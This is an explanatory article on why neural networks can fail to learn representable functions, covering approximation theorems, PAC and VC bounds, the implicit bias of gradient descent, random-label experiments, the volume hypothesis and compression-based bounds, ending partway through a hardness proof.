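# Why neural networks fail to learn functions they can represent

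## What it means to represent a function and to learn it

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the network's answers match the answers in a set of examples. A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights would compute that function, and it learns the function if training ends at such a setting. Being able to represent a function does not guarantee that the network will learn it. For some tasks, researchers have written down working weights that training does not find.

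The target function is the function that the designer wants the network to compute and that the examples come from. It might map the pixels of a photograph to the word "cat", or a pair of numbers to their product.

### Networks, architectures and hypothesis classes

A neural network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons with the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the mathematical theory, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the whole network as a single function of the input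 x and of θ, the list of all the weights and constants.

The architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of neurons in each (the width) and the activation function, all of which the designer fixes before choosing any weights. The functions that the architecture can produce across all possible values of θ form its hypothesis class. A target is representable if it belongs to this class, or if some function in the class comes within a stated accuracy of it. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, writes the exact version as a formula stating that some function in the class agrees with the target on every input. The formula includes neither data nor a method of finding the function. Zhao adds that the condition is meaningful only for a limited class. The class of all functions contains a correct answer to every yes-or-no problem, including problems that no computer program can solve.

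When the input is n bits and the target is always 0 or 1, a designer can write the weights by hand. The network has a single hidden layer, with one ReLU neuron for each input p on which the target is 1. That neuron has weight +1 on the bits that are 1 in p, weight −1 on the bits that are 0 in p, and a constant equal to 1 minus the number of ones in p. It outputs 1 on p and 0 on every other input, because each differing bit lowers the sum by one. The sum of the neurons' outputs is exactly the target, so the network works as a lookup table. For 10 bits it needs at most 1,024 neurons, and an architecture of that width can represent all 2^1024 functions from 10 bits to one bit.

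### The universal approximation theorem

The lookup table works because there are only finitely many inputs. For inputs that vary continuously, the corresponding result is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi and a group around Kurt Hornik proved the first versions in the late 1980s, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved a more general one in 1993. It runs as follows. Let σ be an activation function that is continuous and is not a polynomial. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set K of inputs, and let ε be any tolerance above zero. Then there are a number of neurons k, and weights a, w and constants b for each of them, such that the network

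g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

differs from f by less than ε at every point of K. The condition on σ is necessary. If σ is a polynomial of degree 3, say, then g is a polynomial of degree at most 3 however many neurons it has, and most continuous functions stay out of reach.

The theorem lets k depend on both f and ε and puts no limit on it. Jiao and colleagues therefore describe the classical results as qualitative, and they compare them with later results that give rates. Dmitry Yarotsky proved that deep ReLU networks with P weights can reach an error of about P^(−s/d), where d is the number of input dimensions and s measures the smoothness of the target. At this rate, with d = 10 and s = 1, cutting the error tenfold takes ten billion times as many weights. Andrew Barron found a much faster rate for functions that satisfy a condition on their frequency content.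 For these functions, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of neurons in any dimension, so a tenfold cut takes a hundred times as many neurons. The two results measure error somewhat differently, and both comparisons ignore constants. Whether a network of practical size can represent a target thus depends heavily on the target.

The theorem also assumes that f is available everywhere on K, whereas a learner has a finite list of examples. It guarantees that good weights exist but gives no way to find them. Papers that prove new representation results often include this warning. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks exist whose outputs have any prescribed Betti numbers, which count the pieces and holes of a shape. It cautions that training may not reliably reach those networks, and cites earlier work by Hanin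 and Rolnick on how much smaller the set of functions learned from a given start typically is than the set a network can express. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026), which constructs weights that carry out logical rules, calls expressivity necessary for learnability but not sufficient. In its experiments, training seemed to settle on a different internal arrangement from the constructed one, yet the trained network could still be substantially accurate on inputs unlike the training examples. Many settings of θ can compute the same function, so a network can learn the function without finding the constructed weights.

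### Three sources of error

A loss measures how far a network's output is from the correct output on a given example. It is zero for a right answer and grows with the size of the mistake. A common choice is the squared difference between the two outputs. The expected loss L(h) of a function h is its average loss over the distribution that inputs come from, and the training loss is its average over the m examples in the training set. Designers care about the expected loss, but a training procedure can compute only the training loss. Generalisation is accuracy on inputs outside the training set, which may come from the same distribution as the training examples or from a different one. Most of the theory covers only inputs from the same distribution.

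Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the gap between a trained network and the best possible function into three parts. Let f be the best possible function, h₁ the function in the hypothesis class with the lowest expected loss, h₂ the function in the class with the lowest training loss, and h₃ the function that training actually returns. Then

L(h₃) − L(f) = [L(h₁) − L(f)] + [L(h₂) − L(h₁)] + [L(h₃) − L(h₂)].

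The equation holds because the intermediate terms cancel. Bottou and Bousquet average each bracket over the random draw of the training set. The first bracket is the approximation error, which is zero when the class contains f. The second is the estimation error, which comes from judging functions by a finite sample. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from an imperfect search. Enlarging the hypothesis class lowers the first and tends to raise the second. Which error dominates depends on whether examples or computing time is scarce. Bottou and Bousquet argue that with few examples and plenty of computing time, one can reduce the optimisation error to almost nothing, which leaves the usual trade-off between approximation and estimation. When computing time is the limit, a rougher search over more examples can give a better result.

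When the architecture can represent the target, the approximation error is zero, and the training loss helps distinguish optimization error from estimation error. If the training loss stays high, the optimizer has not found weights that fit the training data. If the network fits every training example but still makes errors on new ones, the optimizer has found a function that matches the target on the training data but not elsewhere.

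In the second case, h₂ is usually not unique if the network is over-parameterised, meaning that it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data. Bottou and Bousquet assume uniqueness for simplicity, but many functions in such a network have a training loss of zero, and any of them could be h₂. Their expected losses may range from perfect to no better than random guessing, so the estimation error has no definite value until one of these functions is chosen, and the formula does not specify which.

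### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Examples alone do not determine which function a learner should choose. Suppose a learner has the correct labels for 500 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs. There are 2^524 functions that fit these labels, one for each way of labeling the remaining 524 inputs. For any input outside the 500, exactly half of these functions output 1 and half output 0, so any answer the learner gives is wrong for half of the functions that fit its data.

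The no-free-lunch theorem is the general form of this argument. For any algorithm that learns yes-or-no labels, and any training set size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a target and a distribution of inputs that give the algorithm at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. Another algorithm learns the same target perfectly, such as one that always outputs that target. No algorithm learns every target well, and one that does well on a family of targets does so because it is biased towards that family.

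This lean is the learner's inductive bias, a neutral term for which function it tends to choose among those that fit the training data. The bias can be strict, as when a designer excludes some functions from the hypothesis class. It can also be a tendency, as when the class contains every function but training ends at some far more often than others. In a network, this tendency depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and how training changes those weights.

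The theorem's argument counts all targets equally, and almost all of the 2^1024 tables on 10 bits have no pattern. The targets people care about are a tiny, atypical selection, so the theorem does not imply that learning them will fail. It does imply that the data alone cannot explain why learning succeeds.

### How many examples are enough

A designer who restricts the class can say how many examples are enough. The standard framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It has two tolerances: ε, the maximum error rate allowed, and δ, the maximum probability that an unlucky sample makes the learner exceed it. A class H is PAC-learnable if there are an algorithm and a number m(ε, δ) such that, for every target in H and every distribution of inputs, m(ε, δ) independent examples are enough for the algorithm to reach an error of at most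 ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such number is the sample complexity of H. Some versions of the definition, including the one in Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, also require m to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Efficient PAC learning puts a similar limit on running time.

For a finite class the calculation is short. Call a function in H bad if its error rate is above ε. The chance that one particular bad function gives the right label on all m examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for m, gives

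m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits the data has error at most ε. When this holds, the learner's error is at most ε whichever of these functions it prefers.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives very different sample sizes for two classes of functions on 10 bits. For the class of all 2^1024 functions, ln|H| is 709.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and dividing their sum by 0.05 gives 14,256 examples. The second class contains only the 1,024 parities, each of which reports whether the number of ones among some chosen subset of the bits is even or odd. Its ln|H| is 6.9, so the formula gives 199 examples. Every parity also belongs to the first class, so a learner looking for a particular parity needs about seventy times as many examples, by this formula, if it starts from the larger class, although the target and the data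 are the same. Mohri's general version for all functions on n bits has the leading term 2^n·ln 2, so one more bit roughly doubles the requirement, compared with an increase of about 14 examples for parities.

These figures are sufficient but not necessary, and the first is clearly too high. There are only 1,024 distinct inputs, and if all are equally likely, about 3,100 random draws are enough to cover 95 per cent of them on average. The figures still differ for a real reason, which is that in the class of all functions, the label of one input carries no information about the label of any other, so the learner has to collect nearly the whole table. After 199 examples, at least 2^825 functions still fit.

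For infinite classes, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, takes the place of ln|H|. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes below some threshold" on a line have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can give a single point either label but can't label the left of two points no and the right one yes. The class of all functions on 10 bits has VC dimension 1,024. The parities on 10 bits have VC dimension 10, because the ten inputs with a single 1 can receive any combination of labels, but 1,024 functions are too few to label eleven inputs in all 2,048 ways. Ignoring running time, a class of yes-or-no functions is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the sample complexity grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

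For ReLU networks, Jiao and colleagues quote a bound on the corresponding measure for real-valued functions, which grows with the number of weights times the number of layers, times a logarithmic factor. Such a bound guarantees nothing when the weights greatly outnumber the examples. They point to bounds on the size of the weights as an alternative that can still be informative. Learning the full class of functions that the 1,024-neuron lookup architecture can represent takes nearly the whole table. If the network nevertheless learns a parity from a few hundred examples, it does so because of a preference for some functions in the class over others. PAC bounds that hold for every function fitting the examples do not account for that preference.

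### Gradient descent and non-convex losses

So far the learner has picked functions from a class as if from a list. A network's training procedure has to search for weights. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient of the training loss, meaning the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

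new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is a small positive number, the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one random example or a small batch, which is cheaper and noisier. The plain name usually covers both.

We can picture a loss that depends on two weights as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position and always steps downhill. If the landscape is a single bowl, it reaches the bottom from any starting point. Such a loss is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Bottou and Bousquet analyse this case for functions that depend linearly on their weights and a loss with a single minimum. They find that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. A non-convex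 landscape may have several hollows of different depths, mountain passes that are level at the top, and wide plains with no slope, so gradient descent may stop far above the lowest point.

Networks with hidden layers generally have non-convex losses. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and the target needs both. Swapping all the weights of the two neurons leaves the function unchanged, so for each setting of the weights that minimizes the loss, there is a different setting that also minimizes it. Halfway between these two settings, both neurons have identical weights and act as one, so the loss is higher. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between two minima would also be a minimum.

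Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Jiao and colleagues note that reaching one does not by itself limit how far the training loss lies above its minimum. Existing guarantees on this gap depend on assumptions about the architecture, the starting weights, the loss and the data. For example, in very wide networks with suitable scaling, the weights hardly move during training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the training loss shrinks by a constant factor per step. Many of the error analyses in the review set the optimisation error to zero, which amounts to assuming that training finds the minimum.

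*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the full training loss cannot, in a polynomial number of steps, learn the class of ReLU networks whose width is proportional to the input length. This is a worst-case result, so it implies that gradient descent cannot learn some targets in the class within that many steps, but most targets may still be easy to learn.

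Learning can require a hard search even without networks or gradients. Mohri's example is the class of logical formulas that join k groups of conditions by "or", with the conditions inside each group joined by "and". The finite-class bound for these formulas grows in proportion to nk, so a modest sample is enough. Yet finding such a formula that fits the sample is intractable, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory. For a fixed k, the search becomes easy if the learner can choose from a larger class, in which "and" joins groups of at most k conditions and "or" joins the conditions within each group. Every formula of the first kind has an equivalent of the second kind. A larger hypothesis class requires more examples, but it can make the search much easier, which is one reason to be careful with the advice that a smaller model is always safer.

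### Four questions for a failure

A target function is learnable by a training procedure if, given a feasible number of examples and steps, the procedure has a high probability of finding weights that compute the function. When a network fails to learn a target, four questions help locate the cause.

1. Is the target representable? A proof, or a set of weights written down by hand, settles this. If the answer is no, a different architecture is the only remedy.

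2. Do the data determine it? They do if every function in the hypothesis class that fits the training data also agrees with the target, to the accuracy required, on the inputs of interest. The answer can be yes for new inputs from the training distribution and no for inputs from elsewhere.

3. Can the search reach it? A training loss that stays high is the usual sign of trouble. If the same procedure succeeds from a better starting point, or with more informative training signals, then the search was at fault.

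4. Does training prefer it? This question matters when the answer to the second is no. Several functions then fit the data, gradient descent reaches one of them, and the inductive bias of the whole procedure decides whether that one is the target.

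## Networks that fit random labels

The inductive bias of training matters only when a network can represent several functions that fit the data. Practical architectures might leave few such functions, since a network built for photographs might have trouble computing an arbitrary function of them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training ordinary image classifiers on random labels.

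### The experiment

Most of the runs used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. After cropping, each photograph is a list of 2,352 numbers. Two of the four networks were reduced versions of Inception and the older AlexNet. Both are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The other two had plain hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons, a single layer in one network and three in the other. Each network had at least 24 weights for every training image. For the random-label runs, Zhang and colleagues gave each training image one of the ten classes at random and kept that label fixed throughout training. They used the same step sizes and other settings as for the true labels.

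The figures below come from training runs without regularisers (additions to training that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights). When trained on the true labels, all four networks classified every training image correctly.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
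| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks trained on random labels necessarily did no better on new images than guessing among the ten classes, which is right 10 per cent of the time, because the labels had no connection with the images. Training went surprisingly smoothly, taking only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels.

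Zhang and colleagues also replaced each label by a random class with probability p, and varied p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the whole training set at every value of p, while the test error rose steadily with p to 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate values, the networks memorised the wrong labels and still learned enough from the correct ones to classify many new images correctly. The networks also fitted the training set when the researchers scrambled the pixels or replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels. Trained on the true labels without regularisers, it reached a test accuracy of 59.8 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

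Regularisers do not account for the difference. Turning them all off lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 with true labels from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. With the penalty on large weights turned on, Inception still fitted the random labels, but AlexNet no longer did.

The same paper proves that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and 2n + d weights in total can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, with the weights chosen so that no two inputs get the same number. Each of the n neurons receives this number and activates if it is above the neuron's threshold. Each threshold is just below the number of a different input. The input with the lowest number activates only one neuron, so that neuron's output weight can be chosen to produce the input's label. The next input activates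 that neuron and one more, whose output weight can be chosen to make up the difference. Repeating this for each input in increasing order produces all n labels. For the training images of CIFAR10, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

### Why capacity bounds become empty

The capacity of a hypothesis class is, roughly, how many different labellings of the data its functions can produce. The VC dimension is one measure of it. Bounds based on capacity have the form

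expected error of h ≤ training error of h + C,

and hold, with high probability over the sample, for every function h in the class at once. The number C depends on the class and on the number of examples, but not on what the labels are.

The Inception network trained on random labels has zero training error and an expected error of about 0.9, so the inequality can hold only if C is at least about 0.9. C is the same when the same architecture is trained on the true labels, because the class and the number of images are the same. The training error is again zero, so the bound allows an expected error of 0.9 or more, but the actual test error was about 0.14. The bound is true, but it is the same for a network that works and for one that is no better than chance.

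Zhang and colleagues make the argument with Rademacher complexity, which is almost a mathematical description of their experiment. With two possible labels, a coin toss decides the label of each training input. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best-fitting function in a class of functions agrees with these labels, averaged over all possible tosses. The scale runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect fit, so a class that can fit every random labelling scores 1. The resulting bound on test error is the training error plus 1, which no classifier could exceed.

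Sharper proofs would not help, because the class contains functions that fit the training data but do terribly on the test data. By the theorem above, a network with 122,352 weights can fit the 50,000 training images with their true labels and the 10,000 test images with wrong ones. It then makes no training errors and gets every test image wrong. If an architecture can represent both this function and a good classifier, any claim about all its functions with zero training error must also hold for the worst one. One therefore cannot predict from capacity which of the two training will return.

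Some older theory analyzes the training algorithm instead of the function class. Uniform stability measures how much the trained function can change when one training example changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that this measure, too, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs. An explanation has to involve both the data and whatever leads training to one fitting function rather than another.

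### One equation in two unknowns

A common explanation is the implicit bias of gradient descent, a tendency to reach certain solutions that comes from how the algorithm updates the parameters and not from any term in the loss. Linear regression is the simplest case in which this bias can be proved.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training set has one example, with input (1, 2) and label 5. The weights fit it whenever

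w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

This is one equation in two unknowns, so the solutions form a line that includes (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The squared loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2), so gradient descent starting from (0, 0) can only move along the line through the origin and (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05 it goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining distance each time, and converges to (1, 2).

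Every solution has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1) for some number t. The two vectors are perpendicular, so the squared length of a solution is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. Gradient descent has therefore found the solution with the smallest norm (length), although the loss contains no term for length. This result depends on the starting point, since from (4, 0) the same procedure converges to (4.2, 0.4), the solution nearest to (4, 0).

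The argument also holds for n examples and more than n weights. Each step of stochastic gradient descent adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels. Any other solution is this one plus a vector perpendicular to every training input, so it is longer.

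A short solution is good for some targets and bad for others. If the label 5 came from the rule 5x₁, the target weights are (5, 0), but gradient descent still returns (1, 2), which predicts 1 for the input (1, 0) instead of 5. The model can represent the target and the training loss is zero, but gradient descent finds a different function. Adding a second example, with input (1, 0) and label 5, would fix this because only the weights (5, 0) fit both examples.

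Preferring the solution with the smallest norm can work well on real data. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm fit for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a kernel method, which is a linear model on features of the image. The test error was 1.2 per cent with no regulariser. Applying a wavelet transform to the images first reduced the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. Minimising the norm can therefore select a solution for one set of features, but the size of the norm does not predict which set of features will generalise better. Zhang and colleagues regard it as only a small part of the explanation. For networks with hidden layers, no comparably simple rule describes in general which solution gradient descent reaches.

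### Guessing the weights

The volume hypothesis is a rival account that gives gradient descent a much smaller role. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly, so almost any method that finds a fit will find one that generalises well. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with a procedure they call guess and check. It draws every weight at random, checks whether the network labels all the training examples correctly, and starts again if it does not.

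The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to tell two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images apart after 2 to 32 training examples. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues note that this network has weight settings that fit the training set but misclassify 10,000 test images. Guess and check did not find those settings, and its test accuracy was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

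The training sets were tiny because guessing takes so many attempts. If each guess labeled every image by a coin toss, fitting 32 images would take about four billion attempts on average. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used other methods without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping the changes that improved the fit. The accuracies were again similar, but they acknowledge that these runs do not test the volume hypothesis directly, because such methods do not sample evenly from the weights that fit the data.

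In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying all the weights of a layer by ten multiplies the outputs by ten. This changes no predicted label, but it lowers the loss if the labels are already right. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights before measuring the loss, and compared only networks whose rescaled losses fell in the same band. They say gradient descent would have done much better without the bands, because guessing mostly finds fits with a higher loss.

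Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity between gradient descent and guess and check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which is large for this network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish once the network labels the training examples correctly. Training then stops early, with the boundary between the classes close to some of those examples. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from this start had an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent, and guess and check had 82.8 per cent. Gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent from the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling the weights of a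 layer does not change the predicted labels. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data, and it improved nearly all of them.

Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the networks to see which effects come from the optimiser. Wider networks generalised better after gradient descent but not after guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Deeper networks generalised worse after guessing and either worse or equally well after gradient descent, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. These results are for at most 32 training images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Their narrowest network generalised well when trained on 400 images, so it has good weights that also fit the smaller training sets, but training on only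 a few images did not find them.

### Larger training sets

Both studies used only a few dozen training examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that, with much larger training sets, the most common kind of fit often generalised at least as well as a carefully trained network, though in one of their cases this advantage disappeared for wide enough networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, and studied sizes in between.

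They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that the number of possible weight settings is finite, and a sampling method from statistical physics. The method flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, so it can estimate how many settings produce each combination, including very rare ones. The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network, with about 76,000 weights, on ten-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. A typical random fit is one with the most common test accuracy among settings that make no training errors.

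| Training images | MNIST, typical random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap narrows from about 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. It also narrows as the number of images grows from 30 to 600 for both the deeper and the wider network that Pakman and colleagues tried. They conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes the more important factor as data accumulate.

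The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mixed. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100. On MNIST, a typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent was still more accurate in every comparison at 600 images. Networks with two-valued weights may also not behave like ordinary ones.

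Other results are also mixed. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, deliberately produced weights that fit the training data but generalise poorly. They found that these weights occupy much smaller volumes than the ones gradient descent normally reaches, which supports the volume hypothesis, although Fan and colleagues accept that gradient descent has helpful biases of its own. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model that multiplies weight matrices together to recover an unknown matrix from partial measurements. They proved that when the model's width is large compared with its depth, the volume hypothesis fails and gradient descent is needed for good generalisation. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's results for wide image classifiers.

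### Why random weights favour small networks

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that drawing weights evenly favours some functions over others. This happens because of redundancy, meaning that many weight settings can compute the same function, and some functions have more such settings than others. They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, generates the labels, and that guess and check draws the weights of a wider network, the student, from a finite set of values.

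Suppose the student has 10 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and a single output, a teacher with 3 hidden neurons computes the target, and each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. The student matches the teacher if 3 of its neurons copy the teacher's and the output weights of the other 997 are zero. This fixes 30 incoming weights and 1,000 output weights. The other 9,970 incoming weights can take any value, because the outputs of their neurons are multiplied by zero. A student with random weights therefore computes the target with a probability p of at least 16^(−1,030). This probability is tiny, but a function that depends on the exact value of all 11,000 weights is even less likely, by a factor of 16 raised to a power in the thousands.

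Buzaglo and colleagues show that guess and check reaches an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

N ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples. This is the formula for a finite class with ln(1/p) in the place of ln|H|. Guess and check would need about 1/p attempts to hit the target itself, so it is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that it could have drawn up before seeing the data. With ε = δ = 0.05, the example needs about 57,000 training examples. Counting all settings of the student's weights would give about 610,000.

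For real tasks, the size of the teacher is unknown. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would account for the ImageNet error of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, if there were a teacher with an eighth of its width and about 241,000 weights. They could not check whether such a teacher exists, because standard training might fail to find it. The theorem is similarly limited as an account of gradient descent, because guess and check cannot get stuck. Given enough examples and unlimited time, guess and check learns any target that a small network computes, including targets that gradient descent never reaches.

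Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. The probability of copying the teacher exactly is then zero, so the proof has to show that nearby weights behave almost identically. If a network of width w and depth d computes the target, a random fit of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n after n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the input and output dimensions. When a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, as in the partly corrupted runs of Zhang and colleagues, the bound is about W times that fraction. For a width of 512, this exceeds 1, and so gives no information, once more than about 0.2 per cent of the labels are wrong. The networks of Zhang and colleagues tolerated far more.

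These theorems do not contradict the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved for wide models. Both bounds grow with the width of the student network, so for a fixed number of examples they guarantee nothing once it is wide enough.

### Soft preferences and short descriptions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the random-label experiment never called for new principles. Wilson holds that a learner's hypothesis class can contain everything as long as its inductive bias is soft, meaning that it favours some functions but excludes none. An example is a polynomial with terms up to x^150. Its loss is the misfit to the data plus a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits them with a straight line, because the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit.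 If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher terms and fits the noise perfectly. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a much older method that assigns probabilities directly to functions, reproduces the result on CIFAR10 with partly random labels, fitting the wrong labels and still generalising reasonably well.

The matching theory is also old. Before seeing the data, assign every function h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

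expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Unlike in the capacity bounds, the added term now differs from one function to the next. P can be chosen to give more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. With this choice, if a trained network h compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

For CIFAR10, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.26 for a network that compresses to 10,000 bits. If that network fits the training data, its expected error is at most 26 per cent. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot compress nearly that far, because anyone with the images could recover the labels from it. Random labels take about 166,000 bits to store in any encoding. The added term is then above 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee, even though the hypothesis class is the same in both cases.

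PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from one function to a probability distribution Q over functions. The bound loosens as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q grows, which measures how much Q narrows the possibilities P allowed. When many weight settings fit equally well, Q can spread over all of them and the divergence is small. Buzaglo and colleagues note that for guess and check the divergence is exactly ln(1/q), where q is the probability that a random guess fits the training set. The volume of fitting weights therefore enters a bound of the kind Wilson defends. Pakman and colleagues likewise treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions, but they object that volume alone is a poor foundation, because whether a fit "generalises well" depends on the target as well as the training set.

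Wilson notes that such bounds give informative guarantees even for language models with billions of weights. They are a good explanation of how a network that could have memorised noise can come with a guarantee. They don't explain why gradient descent so often returns a compressible function, since they hold for any method that produces one. They also don't imply that gradient descent will find such a function when the target is one. For example, ten bits are enough to specify any of the 1,024 parities on 10 inputs, so the bound is excellent for a network that has learned the target parity, whether or not gradient descent can learn it.

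## Recovering a small ReLU network from its outputs

The guarantees for guess and check limit the average error over a distribution of inputs, so a network can meet them and still be badly wrong on a few rare inputs. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that if the target can be any ReLU network of a moderate size, a learner needs impractically many examples to make the error small at every input, even with unlimited computing time.

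### A bound for every learner

The target is a function u of d numbers between 0 and 1, and some ReLU network computes it exactly. The learner knows the network's architecture and a limit c on the size of its weights and biases. It can query u at m inputs, receives exact answers, and can use each answer to choose the next input. It may also choose inputs at random. It then returns a function, which it can compute by any method. It succeeds at uniform accuracy ε if this function is within ε of u at every input.

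The theorem covers networks with L layers of up to 3d neurons each. L includes the output layer, so there are L − 1 hidden layers, and the proof needs at least two of them. If c limits each weight separately, a learner that reaches uniform accuracy ε on all these networks must use at least

m ≥ (Ω / 32d)^d · (1/ε)^d, with Ω = c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / 48,

samples. At an accuracy of 1/1024 this simplifies to

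m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)).

Berner and colleagues give the example d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7. The network then has 15 inputs, six hidden layers of 45 neurons and one output. It has 675 weights in the first layer, 10,125 between the hidden layers and 45 in the output layer, plus 271 constants, so 11,116 numbers are enough to specify the target. But the bound is (2 · 2^7 · 45^5)^15, or about 1.3 × 10^160 samples.

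Finding weights that fit a sample can also be hard, but this theorem does not depend on that. Unlike many results about running time, it also does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

### How a small network makes a narrow spike

The proof uses networks that output zero almost everywhere. With a single input x, consider

10 · ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

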